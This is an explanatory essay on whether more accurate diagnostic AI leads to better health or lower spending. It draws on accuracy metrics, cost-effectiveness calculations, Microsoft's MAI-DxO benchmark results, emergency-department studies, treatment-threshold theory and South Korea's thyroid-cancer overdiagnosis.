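# Does more accurate diagnostic AI make medical care better or cheaper?

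## How diagnostic accuracy, patient outcomes and cost are connected

Diagnostic AI is software that takes in medical data, such as an X-ray or the notes on a patient, and returns a finding or a diagnosis. On many tests it now gets more cases right than the average physician. It is still an open question whether greater accuracy leads to longer or healthier lives, or to lower medical bills. The answer depends on several steps that come after the diagnosis.

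In recent comparisons, AI systems diagnosed patients more accurately than physicians did. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, tested an AI agent called MIRA and four board-certified physicians on the same 311 simulated emergency visits, based on real hospital records. MIRA reached the right diagnosis in 87.8% of them and the physicians in 78.1%. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used 79 real cases from a Boston emergency department. At triage, the first quick assessment on arrival, OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, named the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for two experienced physicians. A newer Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, as Revell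 reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026).

US health spending grew 7.3% in 2025, to $5.7 trillion, and government actuaries attribute the growth mainly to people using more care, not to higher prices (Parduhn, 2026, *US health spending spikes to $5.7T in 2025, though growth should moderate*). The government expects spending to reach $6.0 trillion in 2026, or 18.7% of the economy, and $9.0 trillion, or 20.6%, by 2034 (Rakshit, Telesford and colleagues, *How much is health spending expected to grow?*). An AI tool that makes each diagnosis cheaper can still raise total spending if it leads to more scans, visits and treatment.

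People disagree about how more accurate diagnostic AI will affect health and spending. Some think better diagnosis improves care and saves money, because patients get the right treatment sooner and skip useless tests. Others think it often changes neither treatment nor health, because the doctor would have done the same thing anyway or because the treatment does not help. A third group thinks payment rules determine the result, because they control whether a clinic gains or loses money when AI leads to more care. Caroline Pearson, who directs the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a US organisation that evaluates health technology, said in Axios' *Medicare's health tech spending test* (2026) that clinical AI's effect on spending "could go either way", but that administrative AI is clearly raising spending.

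### Sensitivity, specificity and rare disease

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test identifies. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who correctly test negative. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, so it is the chance that a patient who tests positive has the disease. Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct. Both predictive values depend on how common the disease is as well as on the test.

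Suppose 100 people in a group of 10,000 (1%) have a disease. A test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity finds 90 of them and misses 10. Of the 9,900 people without the disease, it correctly clears 9,405 and wrongly flags 495. So 585 people test positive but only 90 of them are ill, a positive predictive value of about 15%. Negative results are far more reliable, since 9,405 of the 9,415 are correct.

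Now suppose that an updated version of the test raises sensitivity to 95% and lets specificity slip to 93%.

| | Original test | Updated test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity / specificity | 90% / 95% | 95% / 93% |
| Sick people found | 90 | 95 |
| Sick people missed | 10 | 5 |
| False positives | 495 | 693 |
| Positive predictive value | 15.4% | 12.1% |

The update finds five more sick people and flags 198 more healthy ones, about 40 for every extra case. The ratio is this high because sensitivity affects only the 100 people with the disease, while specificity affects the 9,900 without it. In a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the same update would find 100 more cases per 10,000 patients and produce 160 more false positives. An update can therefore be worth using for people who already have symptoms even if it isn't for screening.

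A single accuracy percentage shows none of this. A worthless test that called everybody healthy would be right about 9,900 of the 10,000 people, or 99%. The percentages for MIRA and o1 have a different limit. All of MIRA's 311 patients had one of eight conditions, from appendicitis to pancreatic cancer, so the score measures how well the agent tells one illness from another in sick people, not how many healthy people it would send for a scan.

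### Six levels, from a clear image to value for society

A test can be accurate and still do nobody any good. The usual way of laying out the gap comes from Fryback and Thornbury, who wrote about medical imaging in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991) and sorted studies of a test into six levels. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, adapted the levels to AI software and listed typical measures for each. For a program that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays, they would run like this:

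| Level | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Does the program give consistent output, without errors? | Reproducibility, error rate |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Does it tell X-rays with cancer from those without? | Sensitivity and specificity of the software alone |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Do radiologists judge the image differently once they see the output? | Radiologists' performance with and without AI |
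| 4. Treatment | Do patients get different scans, biopsies or operations? | Changes in treatment or follow-up |
| 5. Patient outcome | Do patients live longer or better? | Survival, illness, quality of life |
| 6. Value to society | Is the gain in health worth its cost? | Economic analysis |

Evidence is harder to collect at higher levels. Level 2 studies need little more than stored images with known diagnoses. Level 3 studies need radiologists to read images both with and without the program. From level 4 on, researchers have to follow real patients, ideally after randomly assigning them to care with or without the AI, and a difference in cancer deaths can take years to appear. Level 6 studies often rely on a decision model, which simulates patients from testing through treatment to outcome.

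Fryback and Thornbury held that success at each level is necessary for the levels above it "but not sufficient", so an improvement at one level may not lead to one at the next. A more accurate program may not change the diagnosis, because the radiologist has already spotted the tumour or distrusts the program and overrules it. Sánchez (2026) argues more generally in *Augmentation or erosion?* that even an accurate model may not improve the reasoning of the doctors who use it. Even when the diagnosis changes, the treatment may stay the same, as when a doctor learns which of two common cold viruses a patient has and recommends rest for either. Treatment may also change but fail to help because the cancer has already spread. If the patient's health does improve, the gain may cost more than anyone is willing to pay.

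In emergency medicine, a more accurate diagnosis may not change a patient's treatment. Brodeur et al., whose model diagnosed more accurately than both physicians, note that emergency department decisions often centre on triage, where the patient goes next and immediate management, more than on diagnostic accuracy. The model's lead also shrank as more information came in. By the time of admission, it was right in 79.7% of cases and the better physician in 75.9%. Much of the model's advantage was therefore in reaching the right diagnosis sooner, which helps a patient only if it changes what clinicians do in the meantime. The study could not test this because the model's second opinions played no part in anyone's care.

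Radiology researchers have tended to assume benefits at the upper levels rather than measure them. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, a review of what imaging contributes to care, describes how accuracy came to be used as a proxy for patient outcomes on the assumption that treatment works, and calls that assumption often invalid. Published studies of AI also focus on accuracy. Antonissen and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed papers on 173 AI imaging products that held European certification by March 2023. They found no papers for 34% of the products, and evidence at level 3 or higher for 31%. Of the papers published since an earlier review in 2020, 57% measured accuracy and 24% addressed any of levels 3 to 6, only slightly more than the 22% before. Large breast screening trials reported results after the search closed,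 so there is now more evidence at the upper levels than these figures reflect, though mostly for breast imaging.

Even good evidence from one hospital may not apply at another with different patients and routines. The *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)*, another adaptation of the six levels, therefore adds a seventh level for how well the AI works locally.

Counting deaths takes a long time, so many studies instead use a surrogate outcome, a measure that stands in for what patients care about. In colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, the usual surrogate for cancers prevented is the number of polyps found. Ekmektzoglou and Rokkas (2026), in *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, point out that the extra polyps AI finds are mostly 5 mm across or smaller. The polyp count could therefore rise substantially with little change in the number of cancers.

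Overdiagnosis means finding real disease that would never have harmed the patient. It is harder to detect than a false positive, which further tests will usually reveal. Because an overdiagnosed patient does have the disease, a study counts the result as correct and the test's sensitivity goes up, so accuracy figures cannot show the problem. First10EM's *Evidence for Diagnostic Tests*, a guide from an emergency-medicine blog, warns that a more sensitive test might be detecting a new spectrum of disease. A treatment that helped patients found by the old test may do little for the milder cases that only the new one finds.

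### Cheaper and cost-effective

The cost of a diagnostic test includes the further tests, referrals, treatment and follow-up that its result leads to. AI adds the cost of storing data, maintaining and securing the software, and training staff. Ekmektzoglou and Rokkas suspect that AI may shift spending from clinical resources to digital infrastructure without reducing it.

To set costs against health, economists use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is one year of life weighted by its health-related quality. Full health has a weight of 1, so ten years at a weight of 0.8 make 8 QALYs. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or ICER, is the extra cost of an option divided by the extra health it yields:

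ICER = (cost of new option − cost of old option) ÷ (QALYs with new option − QALYs with old option)

A health system compares this ratio with its willingness-to-pay threshold, the most it will spend to gain one QALY. If the ratio is below the threshold, the new option is cost-effective, meaning worth its extra cost. It is cost-saving, or cheaper, only if it lowers total spending.

Suppose, using invented prices, that the updated version of the test above costs $5 more per person, or $50,000 for the 10,000 people tested. Following up the 198 extra false positives at $500 each costs another $99,000, while treating five patients early instead of late saves $10,000 each, or $50,000. Total spending rises by $99,000. If each of the five gains one QALY, the ICER is $19,800 per QALY, so a health system with a threshold of $50,000 per QALY would call the update cost-effective even though it raises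 spending. For the update to pay for itself, early treatment would have to save almost $30,000 per patient.

Now suppose that three of the five were overdiagnosed, while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Only two people benefit, so the savings drop to $20,000 and the extra spending grows to $129,000. The ICER becomes $64,500, which is over the threshold even without counting the cost and harm of treating three people unnecessarily.

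Economists call an option "dominant" when it improves health and lowers spending. Summaries of the literature often group dominant options with cost-effective ones. For example, Ekmektzoglou and Rokkas write that all but one of the ten modelling studies they reviewed on AI in endoscopy reported strategies that were dominant or cost-effective. A hospital manager would want to know which strategies were dominant, because those that are only cost-effective require extra money.

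The result of an evaluation also depends on whose costs and savings it counts: the hospital's, the payer's or society's. The $99,000 of follow-up in the example is an expense to an insurer and may be income to a hospital. An evaluation from society's perspective can also count the working days that 198 healthy people lose to appointments.

### Kinds of AI and kinds of payment

Assistive AI gives its output to a clinician, who reviews it before anyone acts on it. Autonomous AI issues a result or decision without a clinician reviewing each case. With assistive AI, a health system pays for the software as well as the doctor, and recovers the money only if the doctor gets through more cases or patients need less care later. Autonomous AI can remove the cost of the doctor's time, so it could save money with no gain in accuracy by matching the doctor at a lower price. The six levels don't capture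 this saving well because they focus on what a physician learns from a test. Autonomous AI also removes a person who might have caught a mistake.

Most image-reading software takes one type of image, looks for one or a few findings and returns a mark or a score, so sensitivity and specificity are good measures of its accuracy. A large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from text, can reason about an open-ended case, list possible diagnoses and recommend what to do next. MIRA, which runs on an LLM, could choose among more than 85,000 options as it ordered tests, weighed diagnoses and planned treatment. The tests such a system orders affect spending before there is any diagnosis, and a study that scores only the final answer doesn't measure that effect.

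Fee-for-service pays for each visit, test or procedure. Capitation pays a fixed amount per patient per period, whatever care the patient uses. Outcome-based payment depends on a measured health result, such as blood pressure under control. Some models mix these approaches. MedCity News' *How Should Clinical AI Be Paid For?* (2026) describes pay-for-performance as a payment per service that goes up or down with quality or financial targets. Fee-for-service is still the main way to pay for professional services in the United States, according to PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), which also argues that today's payment models raise costs wherever clinics adopt clinical AI. ASPE, the policy research office of the US health department, also expects technology's effect on spending and outcomes to depend on the payment system's incentives.

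In the worked example, a clinic paid by fee-for-service earns money from each of the 198 unnecessary follow-ups. A clinic paid by capitation pays for them out of a fixed budget, if its contract covers that care. A clinic paid only for outcomes earns nothing from the follow-ups, and it earns money from the five patients found early only if their health improves on the contract's measures.

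## The case that more accurate AI diagnosis will improve care and lower its cost

People who expect AI to make care better and cheaper point out that doctors miss a good deal of serious disease and also order expensive tests for people who turn out to have nothing wrong. If both problems come from misjudging who is likely to be ill, a system that estimates this more accurately could find more disease with fewer tests. It might therefore improve care without the extra spending that most medical improvements require.

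### Harm from diagnostic error

The best-known US estimate is that 795,000 Americans die or become permanently disabled each year after a diagnostic error, including about 371,000 who die. It comes from *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (2023), by David Newman-Toker, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins University, and colleagues.

The number of people harmed is an estimate rather than a direct count. For a set of major vascular diseases, infections and cancers, the researchers multiplied the number of new cases a year by the share that doctors misdiagnose, and then by the share of misdiagnosed patients who come to serious harm. Both shares came from earlier studies. The researchers then scaled the result up to all diseases, using the mix of illnesses in malpractice claims. Errors in these figures compound when they are multiplied, and the range the researchers consider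 plausible is wide, from 598,000 to just over a million.

The rate of missed diagnoses varies a lot by disease. Doctors miss about 17.5% of strokes but only about 1.5% of heart attacks. Five conditions (stroke, sepsis, pneumonia, blood clots in the veins and lung cancer) account for almost 39% of the serious harm from misdiagnosis, so a tool that was good at diagnosing just these five could in principle prevent much of that harm.

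In *Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Adults Who Died or Were Transferred to Intensive Care* (2024), Andrew Auerbach and colleagues had trained physicians review the records of 2,428 such patients at 29 US hospitals. The physicians found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 23% of them. These were some of the sickest people in each hospital, so the rate doesn't carry over to ordinary patients, and reviewers who know that a patient died may be quicker to see a mistake. The faults most closely linked to errors were in assessing the patient and in choosing and interpreting tests. AI could plausibly help with those, but it would do little for a patient who couldn't get an appointment.

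Errors also cost money. *The Economics of Diagnostic Safety* (Luke Slawomirski and colleagues, 2025), written for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that diagnostic error accounts for 17.5% of health spending in a typical member country. That figure includes overdiagnosis as well as missed and wrong diagnoses, so an AI that finds more disease could lower the cost of missed diagnoses but raise the cost of overdiagnosis.

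### Testing the wrong patients for heart attacks

The main economic evidence that doctors could do fewer tests and still catch more disease comes from *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer. The paper examines which emergency patients doctors test for a heart attack. Doctors use stress tests, which monitor the heart while it works hard, and cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart's arteries to look for blockages. Both are expensive and catheterisation carries some risk, so doctors have to decide which patients are worth testing.

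Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the records of about 246,000 visits to one large US hospital between 2010 and 2015. They trained a machine-learning model on part of the data to predict whether a test would lead to treatment for a blocked artery, using only information the hospital had at the time of the visit. They then compared the model's predictions for the remaining patients with what the doctors had done.

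For patients who had been tested, the comparison was simple because their results were on file. On average, testing looked like reasonable value, at roughly $90,000 per year of life gained. But that average included a large group of patients whom the model rated as low-risk, whose tests seldom found anything and cost several times as much per year of life gained.

It was harder to judge whether untested patients should have been tested, because nobody knows what a test would have found, and the doctor may have had a good reason for not ordering one that wasn't in the record. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what happened to these patients next. Those with a high predicted risk went on to have heart attacks and die at rates high enough that they should have been tested under existing guidelines.

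That still doesn't prove a test would have helped, so the study used a natural experiment. Staff on some emergency shifts test more patients than staff on others, and which shift a patient arrives on is largely a matter of chance. Arriving on a high-testing shift made little difference to health across all patients, but it lowered the death rate among those the model rated as high-risk. Both overtesting and undertesting also appeared in a national sample of patients on Medicare, the US government's insurance scheme for older people.

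Earning money from each test or fearing a lawsuit could explain why doctors test too many people, but not why they leave high-risk patients untested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer blame errors of judgement. Doctors seem to use too simple a picture of risk and to give too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain. If so, a payment reform that only discourages testing would remove useful tests along with wasteful ones, while better predictions could help doctors tell them apart.

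None of the doctors saw the predictions, though, so the savings are hypothetical. They also depend on doctors following the model when it rates a patient low-risk as well as when it flags one. A doctor who tests everyone the model flags, and goes on testing low-risk patients to be safe, would catch more heart attacks but spend more money.

### How Microsoft's diagnostic system works

Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model predicts one thing about one disease. Microsoft built a system meant to work through almost any case, and a test that scores both its diagnoses and its spending. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a June 2025 preprint by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, described the first version, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO).

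The test, called SDBench, consists of 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025 to teach doctors about difficult diagnoses. In most earlier tests of this kind, the AI received the whole case at once. In SDBench, the doctor or AI being tested starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

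A second AI model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases only what the player asks for. It turns down vague requests, so a player has to order a specific blood test instead of "blood work". Players often request tests that the original doctors never ran. At first the Gatekeeper replied that these results were unavailable, which gave away that the player was on the wrong track. The researchers changed it to make up a plausible result that fits the rest of the case. Physicians who checked 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possible problems and agreed that none had leaked the diagnosis.

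A third model grades the final answer from 1 to 5. An answer counts as correct if it scores at least 4, which means any mistake in it is too small to change the patient's care much.

Each round of questions costs $300, the price of a doctor's visit, however many questions the player asks before ordering a test. Software matches each test to a US billing code and looks up its price in a list that one large US health system published in 2023. The total is the estimated cost of reaching a diagnosis, excluding treatment.

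MAI-DxO itself is a set of instructions that makes one LLM play a panel of five doctors:

- The first keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses, with a probability for each, and updates it after every finding.
- The second picks up to three tests that would best separate those diagnoses.
- The third argues against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could rule it out.
- The fourth suggests cheaper tests that would be as informative, and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
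- The fifth checks that the tests exist and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The panel debates, then asks a question, orders tests, or gives its diagnosis if it is confident enough. In one version it also has a budget and can cancel a test after seeing the price.

One case shows where the savings can come from. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had been drinking hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model treated a reaction to antibiotics as a likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. With the panel's instructions, the same model raised the possibility early on that the patient might have swallowed something in the hospital. Its question about hand sanitiser led the patient to admit drinking it, and a blood test confirmed this, for a total cost of $795.

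### More correct diagnoses, at very different prices

For comparison, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 generalist physicians from the US and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians worked through the 56 most recent cases in the same chat window and could not look anything up. They were right 19.9% of the time, and the best of them reached 41%.

| | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
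|---|---|---|
| Physicians, no references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels together | 85.5% | $7,184 |

All three versions of MAI-DxO in the table ran on o3. The version with a budget was right four times as often as the physicians and spent 19% less. Its cost divided by its accuracy is about $3,000 per correct diagnosis, compared with $14,900 for the physicians. The AI systems were scored on all 304 cases and the physicians on only 56, but the AI systems did slightly better on those 56 than on the full set, so the difference in cases doesn't explain the gap.

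Judging by the same table, greater accuracy doesn't lower costs by itself. Among models working alone, the more accurate ones generally cost more, and o3 cost more than twice as much as the physicians. Nori and colleagues think stronger models consider more possible diseases and order more tests to check them. Switching from o3 alone to MAI-DxO with a budget raised accuracy by about one percentage point and cut the cost by 69%, so nearly all the savings came from instructing the system to take cost into account. A hospital that instructed it to be as accurate as possible would get a few more correct diagnoses at three times the cost.

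Microsoft published newer results in *Science* on October 22, 2026, this time also testing physicians who could use textbooks and online references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of the 304 hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians with references and 22% for physicians without them. On a new set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

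A cost-optimised version got 81% of the hard cases right, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. That comparison doesn't show whether it would diagnose patients at a lower cost than a doctor would.

### Real emergency patients

SDBench patients exist only as text that another AI supplies. The emergency department study by Brodeur and colleagues was closer to practice because it used real records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The final version, which *Science* published in April 2026, has three fewer cases than the 2024 preprint, but the triage results barely changed. At triage, o1 scored 67% and the physicians scored about 50% to 55% (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*).

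The researchers picked the patients at random rather than choosing instructive cases. They graded the diagnoses at three points between triage and admission (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). At each point the model had only what was in the record by then, and the notes were unedited.

The study also used written cases to test decisions about what to do for a patient, such as which treatment to begin. The model scored 89% on these, and physicians using their usual resources scored 34%. This result is relevant to the objection that emergency doctors mostly need to know what to do next, which a diagnosis may not tell them. However, the experiment was small, and agreeing with experts about a written case does not show that patients would get better.

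The model also worked from text alone, while the doctors who treated these patients could see how ill they looked. But OpenAI has since replaced o1 several times, so the study probably understates what current models can do. An expert quoted in Medical Brief cautioned that the results do not show AI to be "safe for routine clinical use".

### A forecast of savings across the United States

*The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending* (2023), the most cited forecast of the possible savings, estimates that wider use of AI could cut US health spending by 5% to 10%, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year in 2019 dollars. Nikhil Sahni, George Stein and Rodney Zemmel of the consulting firm McKinsey wrote it with David Cutler, a health economist at Harvard.

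They estimated what particular uses of AI at hospitals, physician groups and insurers might each save, then scaled the results up to the whole country. They assumed that organisations would adopt the technology widely, that tools already available in 2023 would be enough, that the savings were achievable within five years, and that quality and access would not suffer.

Better diagnosis accounts for only a small part of the forecast savings. Hospitals would save mostly by running more efficiently, for example by filling operating theatres, and by preventing harm to patients in their care. Physician groups would save mainly in managing capacity and referrals, and insurers in processing claims and managing care. Most of the forecast savings are therefore not evidence that accurate diagnosis saves money. One could argue that the forecast is too low because it includes so little from diagnosis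 and predates AI systems that diagnose better than doctors.

The five years end in early 2028. US health spending was still growing fast in 2025, which suggests that savings on this scale had not arrived, although spending might have grown faster without AI. Later reviews cast doubt on whether savings this large are realistic.

### Objections and replies

SDBench makes it too easy to get information from patients. Its Gatekeeper answers every clear question accurately, while real patients forget things, leave things out or describe them badly. Its made-up test results also have to fit the case, so they are unlikely to include the harmless oddities that real scans turn up and that doctors then feel obliged to investigate. The benchmark would therefore understate the cost of ordering many tests. Supporters can point to the Beth Israel study, in which the AI did better than the physicians on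 real records, but the model couldn't order tests, so the study can't show what it would have spent.

The choice of cases also favours the AI. Every SDBench case in the preprint ends in a real disease, usually one that is hard to identify, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure false positives or tell how the system would do with everyday illness. An AI that always diagnosed something rare would do well on these cases and badly in a family doctor's clinic, where most headaches have no serious cause. Microsoft's emergency cases partly address this concern. The AI's lead over physicians narrowed from 47 percentage points to 33 on those cases, but it was still large. The number of healthy people the system would send for tests is still unknown, and it may affect spending more than the system's score on hard cases does.

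Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the doctors in the test weren't specialists working together, as they might on a hard case in a hospital. A family doctor who can't explain a patient's symptoms refers the patient to somebody else. Nori and colleagues reply that no single doctor could master the whole range of these cases, and that the AI combines a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth. They leave open whether the AI should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. Comparing it with one physician is fair where specialists are scarce, since a patient there may see only a generalist. The comparison is less fair as a measure of cost, because a wrong first guess leads to a referral in practice, while the figure of $14,900 per correct diagnosis is for doctors who never ask for help.

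The prices are rough too, because they come from one health system and what insurers and patients pay varies widely. Nori and colleagues call their costs a first approximation and argue that they still allow a fair comparison, because every player faces the same prices. That is enough to rank the players, but spending $567 less per case on diagnosis doesn't mean saving $567 on care overall, because the study doesn't count the cost of treatment. If the AI finds four times as many diseases, doctors will have to treat them. Some of that treatment will replace more expensive care later, and some will be new spending. A system built to save money on tests may also behave differently from the general-purpose models that most doctors have. One study found that care plans from LLMs cost about three times as much as doctors' own plans.

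The most serious gap is that neither *Science* study measured how using the AI affected patients. Supporters can reasonably answer that accuracy has to come first, and that SDBench counts a diagnosis as correct only if it would lead to roughly the right care. They can also point to Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study, in which high-risk patients lived longer if they happened to arrive during a shift when doctors tested more patients. This is evidence that testing the right people saves lives, but it covers only one disease, and the extra tests came from doctors' habits rather than an AI's advice.

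Microsoft next plans to test MAI-DxO in a hospital study with Beth Israel. Patients would talk to the system, physicians would evaluate them separately, and researchers would compare the two assessments, EconoTimes reports. Microsoft has not given a start date. The study should show whether the AI still outperforms physicians when patients ramble or forget details, and perhaps how often it suspects disease in people who have none. To learn whether patients do better or care costs less, researchers would still need a trial in which the AI's advice affects treatment.

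## The case that better diagnosis often changes neither treatment nor health

Sceptics expect many trials of that kind to find no benefit, even when the AI is more accurate than the doctors. A doctor can act before a diagnosis is certain, as long as the disease is likely enough to justify treatment. A more accurate test often leaves that judgement unchanged, and when treatment does change, the patient may not benefit.

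Some of the evidence is about diagnostic tests in general. *Systematic review of the effects of care*, which studies scoring rules for diagnosis, cites an analysis of a large sample of randomised trials of tests. In those trials, a test's effect on further testing and treatment did not correlate with its effect on patients' health, and its accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness. Small trials measure health effects imprecisely, which could hide a correlation.

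### The treatment threshold

In 1975 two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, worked out how likely a disease has to be before a doctor should treat it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the derivation. Let B be the benefit of treatment to someone who has the disease, meaning how much better off that person is with treatment than without it. Let H be the harm of treatment to someone who doesn't have the disease. If the probability of disease is p, treatment has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The two are equal when

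p × B = (1 − p) × H

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p = H ÷ (H + B)

The doctor should treat only if the probability of disease is above the threshold. If treatment helps a sick person nine times as much as it harms a healthy one, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. Thresholds vary widely between diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

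Suppose the treatment threshold is 10% and 300 of 1,000 patients have the disease. A test with 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity misses 90 of the sick patients and correctly clears 560 of the 700 healthy ones. So 90 of the 650 patients who test negative, or about 14%, are ill. That is still above 10%, so the test is worthless, because the doctor should treat everyone whatever the result. Leaving patients untreated after a negative result would do more harm than good, because it would spare 560 healthy people the harm of treatment but deprive 90 sick people of a benefit nine times as large per person.

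An improved test with 90% sensitivity misses only 30 sick patients. The chance of disease after a negative result falls to about 5%, so the doctor can safely treat only those who test positive. But in a clinic where 60% of patients have the disease, the chance of disease after a negative result on the same test is about 16%, and the doctor should again treat everyone.

| Patients with the disease | Sensitivity / specificity | Chance of disease after a positive | Chance of disease after a negative | Whom to treat |
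|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% / 80% | 60% | 14% | Everyone |
| 30% | 90% / 80% | 66% | 5% | Positives only |
| 60% | 90% / 80% | 87% | 16% | Everyone |

Pauker and Kassirer extended the model to the choice of tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor should order a test only if the probability of disease lies between two limits. Below the lower limit, even a positive result would not justify treatment, and above the upper limit, even a negative result would not justify withholding it. If testing has no cost or risk, the first test in the example is useful for patients whose chance of disease is between about 3% and 23%, and the improved test between about 2% and 47%. The improvement makes no difference for patients outside the wider range. A perfect test would be useful at any probability, so this argument gets weaker as AI gets more accurate.

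Researchers can check an AI system against the threshold with decision curve analysis, which compares using the model with treating everyone and treating no one across a range of thresholds (*Agentic AI in medicine*, 2026). *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) applies it to an AI that looks for a common heart-valve defect on ultrasound. At thresholds below about 23%, acting on every patient was slightly better than using the model. The defect was relatively common among these patients, so the model might compare better in an ordinary clinic.

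Djulbegovic and colleagues note that doctors' actual thresholds often differ from those the formula gives, and that patients weigh benefits and harms differently. A patient who dreads side effects might want treatment only if the chance of disease is above 20%. That patient would skip treatment at 14%, so even the weaker test is useful to them. For this reason, *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) warns against judging a model by the average patient.

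### Correct diagnoses that do not help

A correct diagnosis may not help if there is no effective treatment. In the formula, B is then zero and the threshold is 100%, so no test result can justify treatment. Patients may still want to know what they have.

For some diseases, nobody yet knows whether earlier treatment would help. In *Is AI solving the wrong problems in medicine?*, the physician Gregory Katz discusses REDMOD, an AI that looks for pancreatic cancer on scans taken before the patient's diagnosis. It found 73% of the cancers, two to three times as many as radiologists did, but also flagged 19% of normal scans. If 1% of the people scanned had an early cancer, REDMOD would raise about 26 false alarms for each cancer it found. Katz asks whether people with a positive result should have more scans, a biopsy or major surgery, and points out that the REDMOD study can't show whether finding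 these cancers early saves lives.

A correct diagnosis can also leave treatment unchanged because the doctor already suspected the disease. AI that learns from medical records is especially prone to this, according to *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026). For example, if doctors order a certain blood test when they suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the order itself helps predict sepsis. A model that uses the order can score well on past records while giving the doctor little new information.

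The last possibility is overdiagnosis, which lowers the average benefit of treatment, B, because treatment can't benefit people whose disease is harmless. In the example, if half the patients with the disease had a harmless form, B would halve and the threshold would rise from 10% to 18%. An estimate of B from trials in people with symptoms may therefore be too high for the patients a more sensitive AI finds.

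### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea's experience with thyroid cancer is the best-known example of large-scale overdiagnosis. The country's national cancer screening programme, launched in 1999, didn't cover the thyroid, but clinics already had ultrasound machines and sold thyroid scans as an extra for $30 to $50, according to The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*. The rate of new thyroid cancers rose tenfold, from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 63.4 in 2012, as Oh, Lim and colleagues (2021) found in *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea*.

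Kang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, counted new cases and deaths among adults. They also counted patients who, more than a month after surgery, still needed care for paralysed vocal cords or damage to the glands that control calcium.

| | New cases | Patients with complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
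| 2006 | 15,943 | 3,043 | 322 |
| 2009 | 32,480 | 5,654 | 342 |
| 2012 | 44,174 | 6,937 | 358 |
| 2015 | 25,165 | 4,294 | 331 |

New cases of thyroid cancer in South Korea almost tripled between 2006 and 2012, while deaths hardly changed. About 93% of patients had surgery. The economic burden of the disease grew from $257 million in 2000 to $1.7 billion in 2010, according to Medical Xpress' *Screening to blame for thyroid cancer 'epidemic' in South Korea* (2016).

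Differences between rich and poor make it unlikely that dangerous thyroid cancer became more common while early treatment saved just enough lives to keep deaths level. In 2012 the richest fifth of adults had 148 new cases of thyroid cancer per 100,000 and the poorest fifth had 85. Richer people had more screening, but they did not die of the disease more often. For lung cancer and stroke, which doctors are less likely to overdiagnose, richer people had fewer cases and fewer deaths.

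Screening may still have saved some lives. Oh and colleagues found that the age-adjusted death rate had been falling since 2002 in men and 2004 in women, and that cancers that had spread to distant organs became rarer after 2010. In Kang and colleagues' data, the death rate fell from 1.0 per 100,000 adults in 2006–2010 to 0.8 in 2011–2015, or roughly 75 fewer deaths a year in a country that was diagnosing up to 44,000 people a year. Even if screening caused the whole decline, a very large number of people had surgery for each life saved.

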